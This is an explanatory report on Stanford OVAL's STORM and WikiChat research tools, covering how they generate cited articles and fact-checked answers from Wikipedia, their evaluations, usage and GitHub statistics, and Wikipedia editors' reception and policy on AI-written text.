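# STORM and WikiChat: the Use and Reception of Stanford OVAL's Open-Source Research Tools

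## What are STORM and WikiChat, and what did the lab release?

STORM and WikiChat are free research tools from the Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL), a Stanford University research group led by the computer scientist Monica Lam. Both run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. STORM takes a topic and writes a long report with citations, laid out like a Wikipedia article. WikiChat is a chatbot that answers questions using Wikipedia. The lab's other projects include SUQL, a system for conversational search over databases and text.

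An LLM can present an invented statement as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. It does this most on obscure topics and on events later than its training data. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. OVAL's researchers thought plain RAG was inadequate for long articles and chatbots. Searching only for an article's topic finds too little of the material the article needs, and a chatbot's model still tends to make something up when the search finds nothing useful. The lab built STORM to address the first problem and WikiChat to address the second.

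### How STORM writes an article

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) focuses mostly on pre-writing, the research and outlining that come before a draft. The researchers found that simply asking an LLM for questions about a topic produces shallow ones, such as when and where the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics was held and how many countries took part. STORM therefore has the model ask questions from several points of view, such as that of an event planner, who would ask about the ceremony's budget and transport.

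In *STORM*, a review in the Wikipedia community's newspaper *The Signpost*, Bayer walks through an example from the paper, an article on the sustainability of large language models (LLMs). The program first has the LLM list related topics, in this case "sustainable development" and "corporate social responsibility", and fetches the tables of contents of the Wikipedia articles on them. It then gives those section headings to the LLM and instructs it to pick a group of Wikipedia editors who would each bring a different perspective. One of these editors is a social scientist who focuses on social and cultural sustainability and the role of non-governmental groups. In the paper's experiments, the LLM came up with five perspectives, and the program added a "basic fact writer" so that the article would not skip the obvious.

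Each perspective then gets its own simulated conversation. The LLM plays both a "Wikipedia writer", who asks one question at a time, and an "expert", who turns each question into search queries and answers from the pages they return. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check an article against reliable published sources. STORM applies this rule only partly, by dropping search results from sites that Wikipedia editors have already listed as unreliable. Each conversation runs for at most five rounds, so the LLM asks at most thirty questions per article.

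The model holds a conversation instead of writing out thirty questions at once because an answer can prompt a new question. Lam and Jiang (2025) give an example from the Olympic ceremony in *Knowledge Curation*, a lecture for a Stanford course. The writer asks which countries took part, and the answer mentions that the athletes enter in a specific order. The writer then asks how the organisers decide that order, which would only occur to someone who had read the first answer.

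After the conversations, the LLM drafts an outline from what it learned in training, then revises it using the research. The sources together are usually too long for the model to process at once, so for each section the program picks the ones closest in meaning to that section's headings. The LLM writes the section from these, with citations. It writes the sections in parallel, so they tend to overlap, and another pass removes the repetition. A final pass adds an opening summary like those in Wikipedia articles. Bayer reports that one of STORM's authors put the price at about 84 cents an article in 2024, using GPT-4 and including search fees.

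The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the research, GPT-4 for the finished articles and You.com for the searches. To test STORM, Shao and colleagues built FreshWiki, a set of good Wikipedia articles that editors had created or heavily rewritten after the models' training data ended. They had STORM write on 100 of those topics and kept the real article on each one out of the search results. These scores are now out of date, but they show which parts of the design helped.

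STORM collected an average of 99.83 different sources per article. Without the perspectives it collected 54.36, and without the simulated conversations 39.56, although the total number of questions stayed the same. The quality of the outlines did not closely track the number of sources. One of the paper's measures, heading soft recall, scores how closely an outline's headings match in meaning those of the human-written article. With GPT-4 writing the outline, the full system scored 92.73% and the version without perspectives 92.39%. The perspectives helped more with specific names in the headings (45.91% against 42.70%). Without the conversations, heading soft recall dropped to 88.75%, slightly below the 89.55% of ordinary RAG. Most of STORM's improvement seems to have come from the follow-up questions in these conversations.

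The other well-known figure is a citation recall of 84.83%, the share of sentences that the cited passages supported. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to judge support. When they checked the failures by hand, they found mostly shaky inferences and loose paraphrases, and less outright invention. Citation recall doesn't measure whether the sources are reliable, so a sentence can match its source and still be wrong. The automatic scores also missed the slanted tone that most of the ten Wikipedia editors in a separate study complained about. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, still found no benchmark that traces a claim through its citation and the source passage to the reliability of the source.

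STORM takes a topic and returns a finished report, without letting the user steer the research along the way. Co-STORM, the collaborative version, lets the user take part. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, describe a discussion among simulated experts (three in their experiments, all run by GPT-4o) who take turns asking questions and answering them from web searches. The user can watch or join in at any point, and the discussion then follows the user's lead. Without intervention, the experts tend to focus on an ever narrower part of the topic, so after two answers in a row a simulated moderator asks a new question. The moderator draws on pages that the searches found but nobody cited, and ranks them by the geometric mean of their similarity to the overall topic and their dissimilarity to the question that turned them up. This favours relevant material that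 nobody asked about. A mind map records what has been discussed and later serves as the outline of a written report. In a small trial, seven of ten participants (70%) preferred Co-STORM to a search engine, and seven of nine (78%) preferred it to a RAG chatbot.

### How WikiChat answers a question

WikiChat is the older tool. Its central idea, described in *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), is to take facts from both Wikipedia and the model's own memory, but to use the memory only where Wikipedia supports it. The process has seven stages. In *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, another lecture from the Stanford course, Lam and Semnani give the example of a user who wants to talk about the men's singles at the 2023 Australian Open.

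1. The LLM writes a search query and notes whether the user needs recent information, a particular year or neither. The program retrieves a few short passages from Wikipedia.
2. The LLM cuts whatever is irrelevant from each passage and boils the rest down to bullet points.
3. Separately, and without seeing those passages, the LLM drafts an answer from memory: Novak Djokovic won, taking a tenth Australian Open title and a 22nd major.
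4. The LLM splits this draft into claims that make sense on their own. Djokovic won the 2023 tournament. It was Djokovic's tenth title there. It was Djokovic's 22nd major.
5. The program searches Wikipedia again for each claim, and the LLM decides whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is too thin to tell. Only supported claims survive.
6. The LLM writes a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
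7. It then criticises and revises that reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of dates.

If the first five stages produce nothing useful, the reply is a polite version of "I'm not sure". Checking each claim separately is tedious, but a sentence can easily contain both a correct claim and a false one, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would either let the error through or discard the correct part.

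About a third of the claims in the draft from memory did not pass the check. Still, in the GPT-4 version, 27% of the claims in the final replies came from the draft, and a system that only summarised search results would have missed them.

Semnani and colleagues built versions on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, Meta's openly available model. To test them they had GPT-4 play the user in conversations about 60 Wikipedia topics, some popular, some obscure and some recent, and paid crowdworkers to compare the chatbots' claims with Wikipedia. The GPT-4 version reached 97.3% factual accuracy, against 66.1% for GPT-4 by itself. On popular topics the gain was small, 98.8% against 94.9%. On recent ones it was enormous, 98.5% against 47.5%. Forty human users then chatted about recent topics of their own choice, half the point being that these are the hardest for an LLM, and here WikiChat scored 97.9% and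 GPT-4 42.9%. (The paper's abstract calls this "55.0% better". The gap is 55 percentage points, so WikiChat was about 2.3 times as accurate.)

"Factual accuracy" here means the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so the measure counts true claims missing from Wikipedia as failures and claims that repeat Wikipedia's errors as successes. GPT-4 had no search engine and was answering questions about events missing from its training data. The test therefore shows how much retrieval and checking added to a 2023 model, not how WikiChat would compare with a chatbot that can search.

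The checking was also slow and expensive. The GPT-4 version took 26.6 seconds to reply, against 5.8 for plain GPT-4, and cost 19.6 cents per claim. With an average of 3.6 claims, a reply cost roughly 70 cents, nearly as much as a STORM article. To address this, the researchers used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. They trained a LLaMA model on the GPT-4 version's inputs and outputs. The resulting model kept 91.1% accuracy and replied in 7.6 seconds.

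### How such systems have changed since

STORM's programmers fixed the order of its steps, and the LLM carries out each one. Newer systems let the model choose the order. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "deep research" agent as a model with three tools (search the web, open a page, stop) that it uses repeatedly to gather evidence before writing a report. Lam and Jiang say STORM, from February 2024, came before the commercial deep research products, which Google launched in December 2024 and OpenAI and Perplexity launched in February 2025.

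A general-purpose model with built-in search can now outperform dedicated research products. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 144 research tasks derived from Wikipedia and measured how much of the relevant knowledge each report covered. Claude Opus 5 with its ordinary built-in search came first at 57.04%, ahead of the best dedicated system, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, at 49.45%. The test did not include STORM or WikiChat.

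*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten newer commercial models and agents had probably never existed. STORM should be less prone to this fault because its model cites from a list of pages that a search engine returned. But when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, dead addresses fell below 1%.

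Searching before answering, as WikiChat does, is now standard in commercial chatbots, and Lam and Semnani say that OpenAI's o1-mini is fast enough to run WikiChat's pipeline without distillation. OVAL has moved on to databases. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Co-STORM for a first round of web research, then has GPT-5 query a database, form a thesis and write a report around that thesis. Before the report is final, the model compares each section with its cited sources and flags unsupported claims. WikiChat was built around a check of this kind, which STORM lacked.

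### What the lab released

OVAL published both programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and each has a repository, a page that holds its code and history. Other users can star a repository to bookmark it, or fork it to get their own copy to change or keep. WikiChat is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and STORM under the MIT licence, both of which allow anyone to use, alter and sell the software on light conditions. Ecosyste.ms' *stanford-oval/storm* and *stanford-oval/wikichat*, records in an index of open-source projects, preserve the repositories' creation dates and the lab's announcements. piwheels' *knowledge-storm* (2025) lists the release dates of STORM's installable version, a Python package called knowledge-storm.

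| Date | Release | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | WikiChat repository | Code under Apache 2.0 |
| 8 January 2024 | Distilled WikiChat models | LLaMA-2 versions that run on a user's own machine |
| 24 March 2024 | STORM repository | Code under MIT |
| July 2024 | First knowledge-storm packages | STORM as an installable library, with support for users' own documents |
| 22 August 2024 | WikiChat 2.0 | Ten languages, tables and infoboxes, more than 100 LLMs |
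| 25 September 2024 | knowledge-storm 1.0.0 | Co-STORM |
| 23 January 2025 | knowledge-storm 1.1.0 | Connection to many more LLMs through the LiteLLM library |
| 29 September 2025 | knowledge-storm 1.1.1 | Later package update |

Besides FreshWiki, the lab released WildSeek, a dataset of 100 pairs of a topic and a goal entered by real STORM users. WikiChat 2.0 came with a free search service covering ten language editions of Wikipedia. Running the code with a commercial LLM takes some technical skill and a paid account with the provider. Anyone without these could use the free websites, a WikiChat demo and a STORM "research preview". The lab counted 820,000 users of the STORM site by September 2025.

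STORM's version 1.1.1 appeared as a package without a matching release on GitHub. In December 2025, the listing that carries stanford-oval's *knowledge-storm v1.0.0 & EMNLP 2024 Paper Accepted!* (2024) still showed 1.1.0 as the latest version. Beam's *stanford-oval/storm*, an automated tracker and not a strong source, reported in May 2026 that the code had last changed about a year earlier. WikiChat's announcements stop at 2.0, and neither tool appears to have had a newer release.

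## How many people used the tools, and what do the GitHub figures show?

By the lab's count, 820,000 people had used the STORM website by September 2025. That is a lot for a university research project, but those users had generated only 1.4 million articles, or about 1.7 each. On GitHub, STORM had roughly 31,000 stars in October 2026, although nobody had changed its code for a year. WikiChat had about 1,600 stars, and OVAL doesn't seem to have published a user count for it.

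### STORM's users

All the user figures come from Stanford, and there is no sign that anyone outside the university has checked them. The earliest is 8,777 users, which Jiang and colleagues counted in mid-2024 while building WildSeek, the dataset of users' topics and goals. According to Bayer, one of STORM's authors told a Wikipedia meetup in San Francisco on 11 July 2024 that around 10,000 people had signed up. The next day STORM was at the top of GitHub's trending page, a daily list of projects attracting attention.

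By late September 2024, the total had passed 75,000 users and 114,000 articles, according to that year's version of Lam and Jiang's lecture, which they gave with STORM's lead author, Yijia Shao. Another slide gives "over 50,000", probably left over from an earlier draft. The GitHub listing may have caused some of this growth, but no source records where the new users came from.

The lab wrote in the repository's README, the documentation that visitors see first, that more than 70,000 people had tried the research preview. That figure was about right in September 2024, but it was still there in May 2025, when Ecosyste.ms copied the page, and by then it was well out of date.

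In February 2025 OVAL held a workshop about its "Public AI Assistant", a wider project that also let people search Wikidata (Wikipedia's sister database) and US Federal Election Commission data. The event page, Stanford HAI's *The First Workshop of a Public AI Assistant to World Wide Knowledge* (2025), reports 200,000 users from 175 countries for the assistant and doesn't mention STORM by name. STORM probably accounts for most of them, because the page describes people using the assistant "to research the internet", which is what STORM does, and 200,000 falls between STORM's totals for September 2024 and September 2025. This is an inference, but the 200,000 should not be added to the other totals, since the same people may be counted in both.

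The latest totals are from the September 2025 lecture, where Lam and Jiang reported 820,000 users and 1.4 million articles for the STORM site, which by then included Co-STORM. They also listed 250,000 pieces of feedback and 2.7 million instances of "browsing", which they did not define on the slides.

These totals are all cumulative, so they don't show how many people were using STORM at any one time. Someone who logged in once in 2024 counts as much as someone who came back every day. The 8,777 users in the WildSeek count were people who had accessed the site with a Google account. Together they had entered only 6,608 different pairs of a topic and a goal, so some of them must have logged in and left, typed something the lab rejected, or entered the same thing as another user.

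The article totals are more useful. At most 350,000 of the 820,000 users can have written four or more articles, because four each would account for all 1.4 million. At least 57% therefore wrote three or fewer. By the same reasoning, at most 17% wrote ten or more.

In the year between the two lectures, users generated nearly 1.3 million articles, an average of about 3,500 a day. So at most about 3,500 people generated articles with STORM on an average day, and probably fewer, since some would have made more than one. That is a respectable number for a free academic website, though far smaller than 820,000.

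There is no comparable figure for WikiChat. Stanford OVAL's home page lists the project's awards and papers but no user count. In the FAQ for the WikiChat demo, the lab said that it kept the text of conversations for research and collected nothing else about visitors. If so, it could count conversations but would have trouble counting people. The demo ran on GPT-3.5 by default to save time and money. Visitors had to choose a "Most Factual" setting to get the more accurate version, and many probably never did.

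### What people used STORM for

The STORM site asked users for a topic and their purpose in researching it. One user wanted to know whether NMN supplements slow ageing in humans. Another was researching recent US court cases about hardware technology, and a third was studying the use of large models to detect anomalies in blockchains. Some users had more or less decided on the answer, like the one who asked how sharing a currency would make trade cheaper and enrich the countries that joined.

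These examples come from WildSeek and show how varied the topics were. They don't show what most people did with the site, because Jiang and colleagues built the dataset to test Co-STORM and selected heavily. They rejected topics that were illegal, harmful, sexual, personal or not in English. They then used fixed rules and GPT-4o to remove entries without a serious purpose, and picked 100 of the rest to cover 24 categories, from science to lifestyle and leisure. A category with thousands of requests could end up with about as many entries as one with a few dozen. Working out how much of STORM's traffic was homework, for example, would require the full set of 6,608 pairs, but the lab released only the 100.

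In lectures in 2025, Lam and Jiang listed more than twenty fields in which people had used STORM, including agriculture, law, gaming and emergency management, but didn't say how much of the use came from each. The STORM author at the San Francisco meetup said only that people used it for many things besides replacing Wikipedia.

### What it cost to run

Users paid nothing, and OVAL ran the site on free credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In July 2024 three people were developing the software, according to Bayer. One of them estimated that summer that each article cost 84 cents to generate. At that rate, the 114,000 articles generated by September 2024 would have cost about $96,000, and the 1.4 million generated by September 2025 nearly $1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, since the price of running language models fell over that year, but the cost must still have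 been large for a team of three.

Bayer also mentions a much lower estimate from a reviewer for the website R&D World, who ran STORM's code independently and reported that a draft article cost half a cent, less than a hundredth of the lab's figure. Bayer suspects that free credits from OpenAI covered some of the real cost, which seems likely.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Verdant Foundation and discounted searches from You.com for their experiments. The lab also thanks Vercel, a web-hosting company, in the README. Stanford OVAL lists the National Science Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among its funders but doesn't say which of them paid for STORM.

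The user counts show how many people wanted to try STORM when it was free, and it is hard to guess how many would have paid even 84 cents.

### How the stars grew

GitHub displays a project's current number of stars, so tracing its growth requires dated copies of that figure. One comes from an archived version of the Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab's GitHub page from December 2025. The others come from Ecosyste.ms, SourcePulse's *storm by stanford-oval* and Beam, which are indexes that copy GitHub's figures. Beam's *Is stanford-oval/storm still actively maintained?* (2026) dates from May 2026, and its fuller profile of STORM dates from October. The last column below gives the average growth since the row above, with the first entry measured from the repository's creation in March 2024.

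| Date | Stars | Forks | New stars a month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | 24,212 | 2,140 | 1,800 | Ecosyste.ms |
| About mid-July 2025 | 26,518 | 2,390 | 1,000 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 4 December 2025 | 27,700 | 2,500 | 250 | Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab |
| February 2026 | 27,928 | – | 100 | SourcePulse |
| May 2026 | 28,223 | – | 100 | Beam |
| October 2026 | 31,000 | 3,000 | 550 | Beam |

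STORM gained about 500 stars a month from May to December 2025, and most of the new stars came before mid-July. The slowdown may have started before May, because the figure of 1,800 is an average over more than a year and probably includes a burst around the time STORM was trending.

The 2026 figures of 28,000 and 31,000 stars are five months apart, so both can be right. If they are, growth picked up a lot over the summer. Beam counted only 54 new stars in the 30 days before its May page, about a tenth of the later rate. The code didn't change during those months, so nothing in the repository explains the increase. GitHub keeps the date of each star, and those dates would show whether both figures are right.

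WikiChat's star count followed a similar curve at a much smaller scale. It had 854 stars in May 2024, seven months after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms. By 1 March 2025 it had 1,386, according to the index RepositoryStats, and by December about 1,500. It gained roughly 125 stars a month until May 2024, then 55 a month until March 2025, and about 13 a month until December. Beam listed 1,600 stars in October 2026.

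There are two possible explanations for why STORM's growth on GitHub slowed, but both are guesses. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity had launched competing products by February 2025, and developers may have lost interest in an older open-source tool. But if the 200,000 users at the time of the workshop were mostly STORM's, the website gained about three quarters of its users after February 2025, so the competition can't have put off the general public very much. The other possibility is that most developers likely to star STORM had already done so.

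### What the other GitHub figures measure

GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. Starring a project takes one click, people seldom undo it, and most of STORM's users had no reason to visit GitHub. In late 2025, STORM's website had about thirty users for every star.

Fork counts add very little to the star counts here. STORM had roughly one fork for every eleven stars in May, July and December 2025, and WikiChat's ratio was almost the same in May 2024, March 2025 and December 2025. Forks and stars rose together so closely that both probably measured attention. Finding out how many people modified their copy would require looking for forks with new code.

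The GitHub figures are much lower for activities that take more effort than starring a project. In May 2025 STORM had more than 24,000 stars but only 176 watchers, people who had asked GitHub to notify them about changes. WikiChat had 19 watchers that March. Beam lists 26 contributors to STORM's code and four to WikiChat's. These contributor counts include the lab's own programmers, so the lab accepted work from very few outsiders. The code could still be widely used, because the licence lets a company build on STORM without telling anyone.

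Open issues, the unresolved problems and requests that people have posted on a repository, are better evidence that people are running the software. STORM had 64 open issues in early May 2025 and 82 by mid-July. People were posting issues faster than the lab closed them, which suggests that STORM was in use and had too few maintainers.

The lab doesn't appear to have published a download count for the knowledge-storm package. Beam gives each project an "install velocity" score, but STORM and WikiChat both score exactly 497 and also have identical scores for code growth, so these are probably default values. Even a download count could overstate the number of users, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

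### The present state of the code and the websites

Beam dates STORM's last change to 30 September 2025, the day after the lab published version 1.1.1 of the package. That date fits both SourcePulse's "4 months ago" in February 2026 and Beam's "1y ago" in October 2026. SourcePulse counted three pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and one new issue in the 30 days before its February copy, so people outside the lab still had some interest in STORM. The same page describes STORM as "actively developed", apparently based on the README, while Beam classes it as "dying".

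The lab kept updating WikiChat for a few months after its last update to the better-known STORM. According to the software vendor dev.co, the lab released WikiChat version 2.1 on 29 April 2025 and last updated the repository on 31 January 2026. Beam also classes WikiChat as dying.

The simplest explanation for the lack of updates to STORM is that the researchers moved on to other work. Shao worked with Lam during a first-year rotation and now has a different adviser, Diyi Yang. Jiang is still in Lam's group but lists newer work on databases, agents that collaborate with people, and agents' memory. Neither gives this as the reason.

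It is less clear whether the STORM website still runs. Lam and Jiang were giving students its address in September 2025. *STORM / Co-STORM*, an online assessment from May 2026, lists a "live research preview with 70k+ users", but that number comes from the old README, so the description may have been copied from there without a visit to the site. There is even less evidence about whether the WikiChat demo still runs. RepositoryStats listed its address in March 2025, and no later source reports using it.

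## What did Wikipedia editors make of the tools?

Wikipedia editors seem to have liked STORM better for research than for writing, though very few of them recorded an opinion. The lab paid ten editors to judge STORM's articles. All ten expected the tool to help them prepare to write, but most disliked the articles' tone. Editors writing on their own account produced one long review of STORM, in *The Signpost*, which has two reader comments. English Wikipedia has since banned AI-written article text in response to the volume of it from all sources, but editors may still ask an LLM for ideas and outlines.

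### The lab's study of ten editors

Shao and colleagues recruited editors through a page on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate Wikipedia and its sister projects, and by contacting people who had recently approved new articles. The ten participants each had at least 500 edits and more than a year's experience, and three had contributed for over 15 years. Each received $50.

The researchers picked 20 topics from FreshWiki and had STORM and a simpler program each write an article on every topic. The simpler program searches for the topic, outlines an article from the results and then searches again for each section heading, without STORM's perspectives or simulated conversations. Two editors judged each pair of articles, for a total of 40 comparisons, or about four per editor. They preferred STORM's article 26 times and the simpler program's 14 times. They also rated each article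 from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Quality | Simpler program | STORM | p-value | Agreement between editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.63 | 4.03 | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| Organization | 3.25 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 0.221 |
| Relevance | 3.93 | 4.15 | 0.347 | 0.256 |
| Coverage | 3.58 | 4.00 | 0.084 | 0.346 |
| Verifiability | 3.85 | 3.80 | 0.843 | 0.388 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the p-value for organization is. It would also pass the stricter threshold of 0.01, which adjusts for testing five qualities at once.

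The paper's abstract presents both organization and coverage as improvements because the share of ratings of 4 or higher rose by 25 percentage points for organization and 10 for coverage. The rise in coverage is a difference of four ratings out of 40. The scoring guide describes a 4 for coverage as only "acceptable breadth" and a 5 as "good coverage".

Verifiability didn't improve. The editors applied Wikipedia's own standard, which also rules out original research, including conclusions that none of the sources draws. When they preferred the simpler program, they often gave STORM the lower verifiability score because it tended to connect facts that its sources had not connected. One editor objected to American polling and links to climate change in an article on Typhoon Hinnamnor. Another complained of a long digression about the rock band KISS in an article on the 2022 Australian Football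 League final. STORM's extra research may have made this worse by giving the model more unrelated material to connect.

Seven of the ten editors said STORM's articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral". One counted 17 uses of "significant" in the article on Lahaina, Hawaii. Another thought the article on a Taylor Swift album was biased towards Swift. The researchers mostly blamed the web pages STORM found, many of which were promotional.

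The paper prints one STORM article in full, about the Foo Fighters drummer Taylor Hawkins, and it has the same fault. One section is called "Tragic Passing", and the text calls Hawkins "an unforgettable icon". The article also gives two different years for the founding of his other band, the Coattail Riders, and says he was born in "Fort Walton, Texas", when he was born in Fort Worth.

At the end, each editor compared a STORM article with the real Wikipedia article on the same topic and filled in a short questionnaire. A couple thought the STORM articles had more depth or background, but the researchers report that editors found them less informative than the real ones. All ten agreed that STORM could help with their own pre-writing, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. Seven thought it could be useful to the Wikipedia community, and one disagreed.

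### Do experienced editors find STORM helpful?

Shao and colleagues conclude that the editors in their study "unanimously agree that STORM is helpful for their pre-writing stage". The editors were predicting this, because in the study they read and rated finished articles but did not use STORM to research or write anything. An editor might like an outline and a long list of sources, then find that checking those sources takes longer than starting from scratch.

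Ten people is also a very small sample. If a quarter of all experienced editors thought STORM was no help, a random group of ten would still unanimously call it helpful about one time in 18. These ten were volunteers rather than a random sample, and people who volunteer to read AI-written articles are probably more curious about AI than most editors, some of whom want nothing to do with it.

The 26-to-14 preference for STORM is weaker than it sounds. Forty coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, and even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 40 judgements as independent when the same ten people made all of them.

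The last column of the table shows how far two editors agreed about the same article, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb is not to draw even tentative conclusions from ratings with an alpha below 0.667, and all five scores are far below that. The lowest is for organization, the one quality on which STORM clearly did better. The improvement could still be real, since disagreement between raters usually obscures real differences rather than creating false ones. But an average of 4.00 is a poor guide to what any particular editor would think of a STORM article.

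The simpler program that STORM beat was the lab's own, and it had done best of the alternatives in the automatic tests. STORM's win suggests that its additional research steps produce a better-organized article. It doesn't show that editors would choose STORM over ChatGPT or the search engine they already use, and the questionnaire didn't ask them to compare it with anything.

The editors' complaints are better evidence than the ratings. The researchers counted 12 comments about slanted or emotional language and 11 about unrelated facts or sources. The second complaint fits the lab's separate check of STORM's citations, in which shaky inferences were the most common error. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the lab's: ten editors thought STORM looked promising for research and could explain quite precisely why its text was not ready for Wikipedia.

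### The Signpost's review

In an August 2024 review for *The Signpost*, Bayer, who had no part in the study, called STORM the most advanced published system for creating Wikipedia-like articles and "a significant step forward". Bayer also suggested that AI had come a bit closer to replacing much of the work of Wikipedia's writers.

The main reservation was about STORM's source filter, which removes only the sites that Wikipedia editors have already listed as unreliable. Most websites have never been discussed, so they pass the filter however unreliable they are. Bayer found this a significant limitation for anyone hoping to turn the output into a real article. STORM could instead search only academic work through Google Scholar, but one of its authors pointed out that paywalls would be an obstacle.

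Bayer also had STORM write about the German Press Council, which handles complaints about the German press. There are few good sources on it in English. Most of the references were solid, but several were about Luxembourg's press council, the German Ethics Council, or Germany's role in the UN Security Council. These were all real pages, which the search engine had returned because their names or subjects were similar. The simulated experts, which were instructed to support every sentence with the gathered information, did not detect the mismatch. A blocklist of bad publishers can't catch this kind of mistake, because a page about the wrong subject can come from a reliable publisher.

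This one article can't show how often STORM confuses organizations, but it is a useful test because it resembles the articles Wikipedia still needs. Subjects without an article often lack extensive coverage in English, while the lab's experiments used topics that tend to have plenty, such as recent disasters, albums and sports finals, drawn from among Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages.

R&D World generated its half-cent article with GPT Researcher, a separate open-source project, not with STORM. The test code printed in Buntz (2024), *Write a Wikipedia-style article draft in a few minutes*, downloads and runs GPT Researcher. The article's low price, which Bayer tentatively attributed to free credits, therefore has no bearing on what STORM costs. Bayer had also tried another developer's version of STORM, built from the published paper, and paid roughly as much as the lab had estimated.

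Buntz had asked for an article on double descent, a pattern in machine learning in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model gets bigger. He got a short explanation with five references, including Wikipedia's own article on the subject. Buntz called it "well-sourced" and "a pretty good first draft", but two references combine the title of one paper with the web address of another. In later tests on narrower topics, Buntz noticed some invented sources. These are faults in GPT Researcher, not STORM.

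Two readers commented under the *Signpost* review. PAC2 thought that STORM was solving a "false problem", because Wikipedia's editors enjoy doing research and writing articles. PAC2 thought Wikipedia needed more editors, and a more diverse group of them, and did not think STORM would help with that. Baudshaw also doubted that STORM would do much for the community, but pointed out that Wikipedia had used bots for years. Baudshaw thought Wikipedia should allow AI-written articles with restrictions, if they received at least as much scrutiny as human-written ones.

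Two comments can't represent a community of many thousands, but PAC2's objection is interesting because better technology would not resolve it. Even with flawless citations, STORM would still do the part of the job that PAC2 says editors like. All ten editors in the lab's study, however, were happy to have help with that part.

The lab never proposed putting STORM's articles on Wikipedia. Its project page on Meta-Wiki is titled "Wikipedia type Articles Generated by LLM (Not for Publication on Wikipedia)", and Shao and colleagues say they kept their experiments away from live pages and published none of the generated articles online. One of the researchers took questions about STORM at the San Francisco meetup. According to Bayer, the team was then working on feature requests from interested parties.

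### WikiChat's award

WikiChat was better received, perhaps because it uses Wikipedia to answer questions and doesn't write articles for it. An earlier research column in *The Signpost*, *Wikipedia-grounded chatbot "outperforms all baselines" on factual accuracy* (Jullien, Kolbe and Bayer, 2023), covered a preprint of the WikiChat paper. Bayer, who also wrote this review, said that WikiChat "impressively outperforms" the two systems in the comparison, but noted that neither ChatGPT nor Bing AI was among them. The final paper added GPT-4 to the comparison, but without a search engine, so the objection still partly holds.

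The column also highlighted the WikiChat researchers' finding that even GPT-4 was much worse than people at deciding whether a passage supports a claim, which matters to editors who hope to check citations automatically. The researchers therefore paid people to do it. A year later, the STORM paper used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, for the same task.

In June 2024 the WikiChat paper won the Research Award of the Year from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The ceremony took place at Wiki Workshop (2024), an online research meeting. According to the Foundation's *Awards Archive*, WikiChat was one of two winners from almost 200 peer-reviewed papers published in 2023. The other explained how English Wikipedia had become more reliable as editors who supported fringe content left.

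The award doesn't show that editors used WikiChat or wanted it. The Wikimedia Foundation's research team set up the prize to recognize research that could have a significant impact on Wikimedia projects, and volunteer editors don't vote on it. The stated reason for choosing WikiChat was that it highlighted "the importance of human-curated and managed high-quality content". The Foundation was at least partly praising the volunteers, whose articles had made the chatbot accurate.

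### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

When the lab ran its study, English Wikipedia had no guideline specifically against writing articles with an LLM. It adopted one on 24 November 2025, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). The first version was only two sentences long. It said that LLMs can be useful but are bad at creating entirely new articles, and that editors should not use them to generate new articles from scratch. It did not cover adding generated paragraphs to an existing article.

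Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors had seen this version as a placeholder. Editors replaced it in March 2026, after a discussion in which more than 40 of them took part and support was overwhelming. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now forbids using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content" in both new and existing articles.

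There are two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the LLM adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows that within a week the wording had tightened from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", such as corrections to spelling and punctuation. Editors may also use an LLM to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages. They must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is accurate, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, and must check the original article's sources.

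The rule covers every LLM and was not a response to STORM. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* attributes it to a growing number of reports to administrators about AI text, which were overwhelming editors. Baudshaw's suggestion to give every AI-written article at least as much scrutiny as a human-written one has the same problem, because a program can produce articles much faster than volunteers can read them.

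Checking AI text is slow partly because the citations often look fine. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, ran AI-detection software on 3,078 articles from its programmes. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its review of 2025, reports that the software flagged 178 of them. More than two thirds of the flagged articles cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. Editors can discover this only by opening each source and reading it. Most of the students had probably used ordinary chatbots rather than STORM, but a STORM article would need the same checking.

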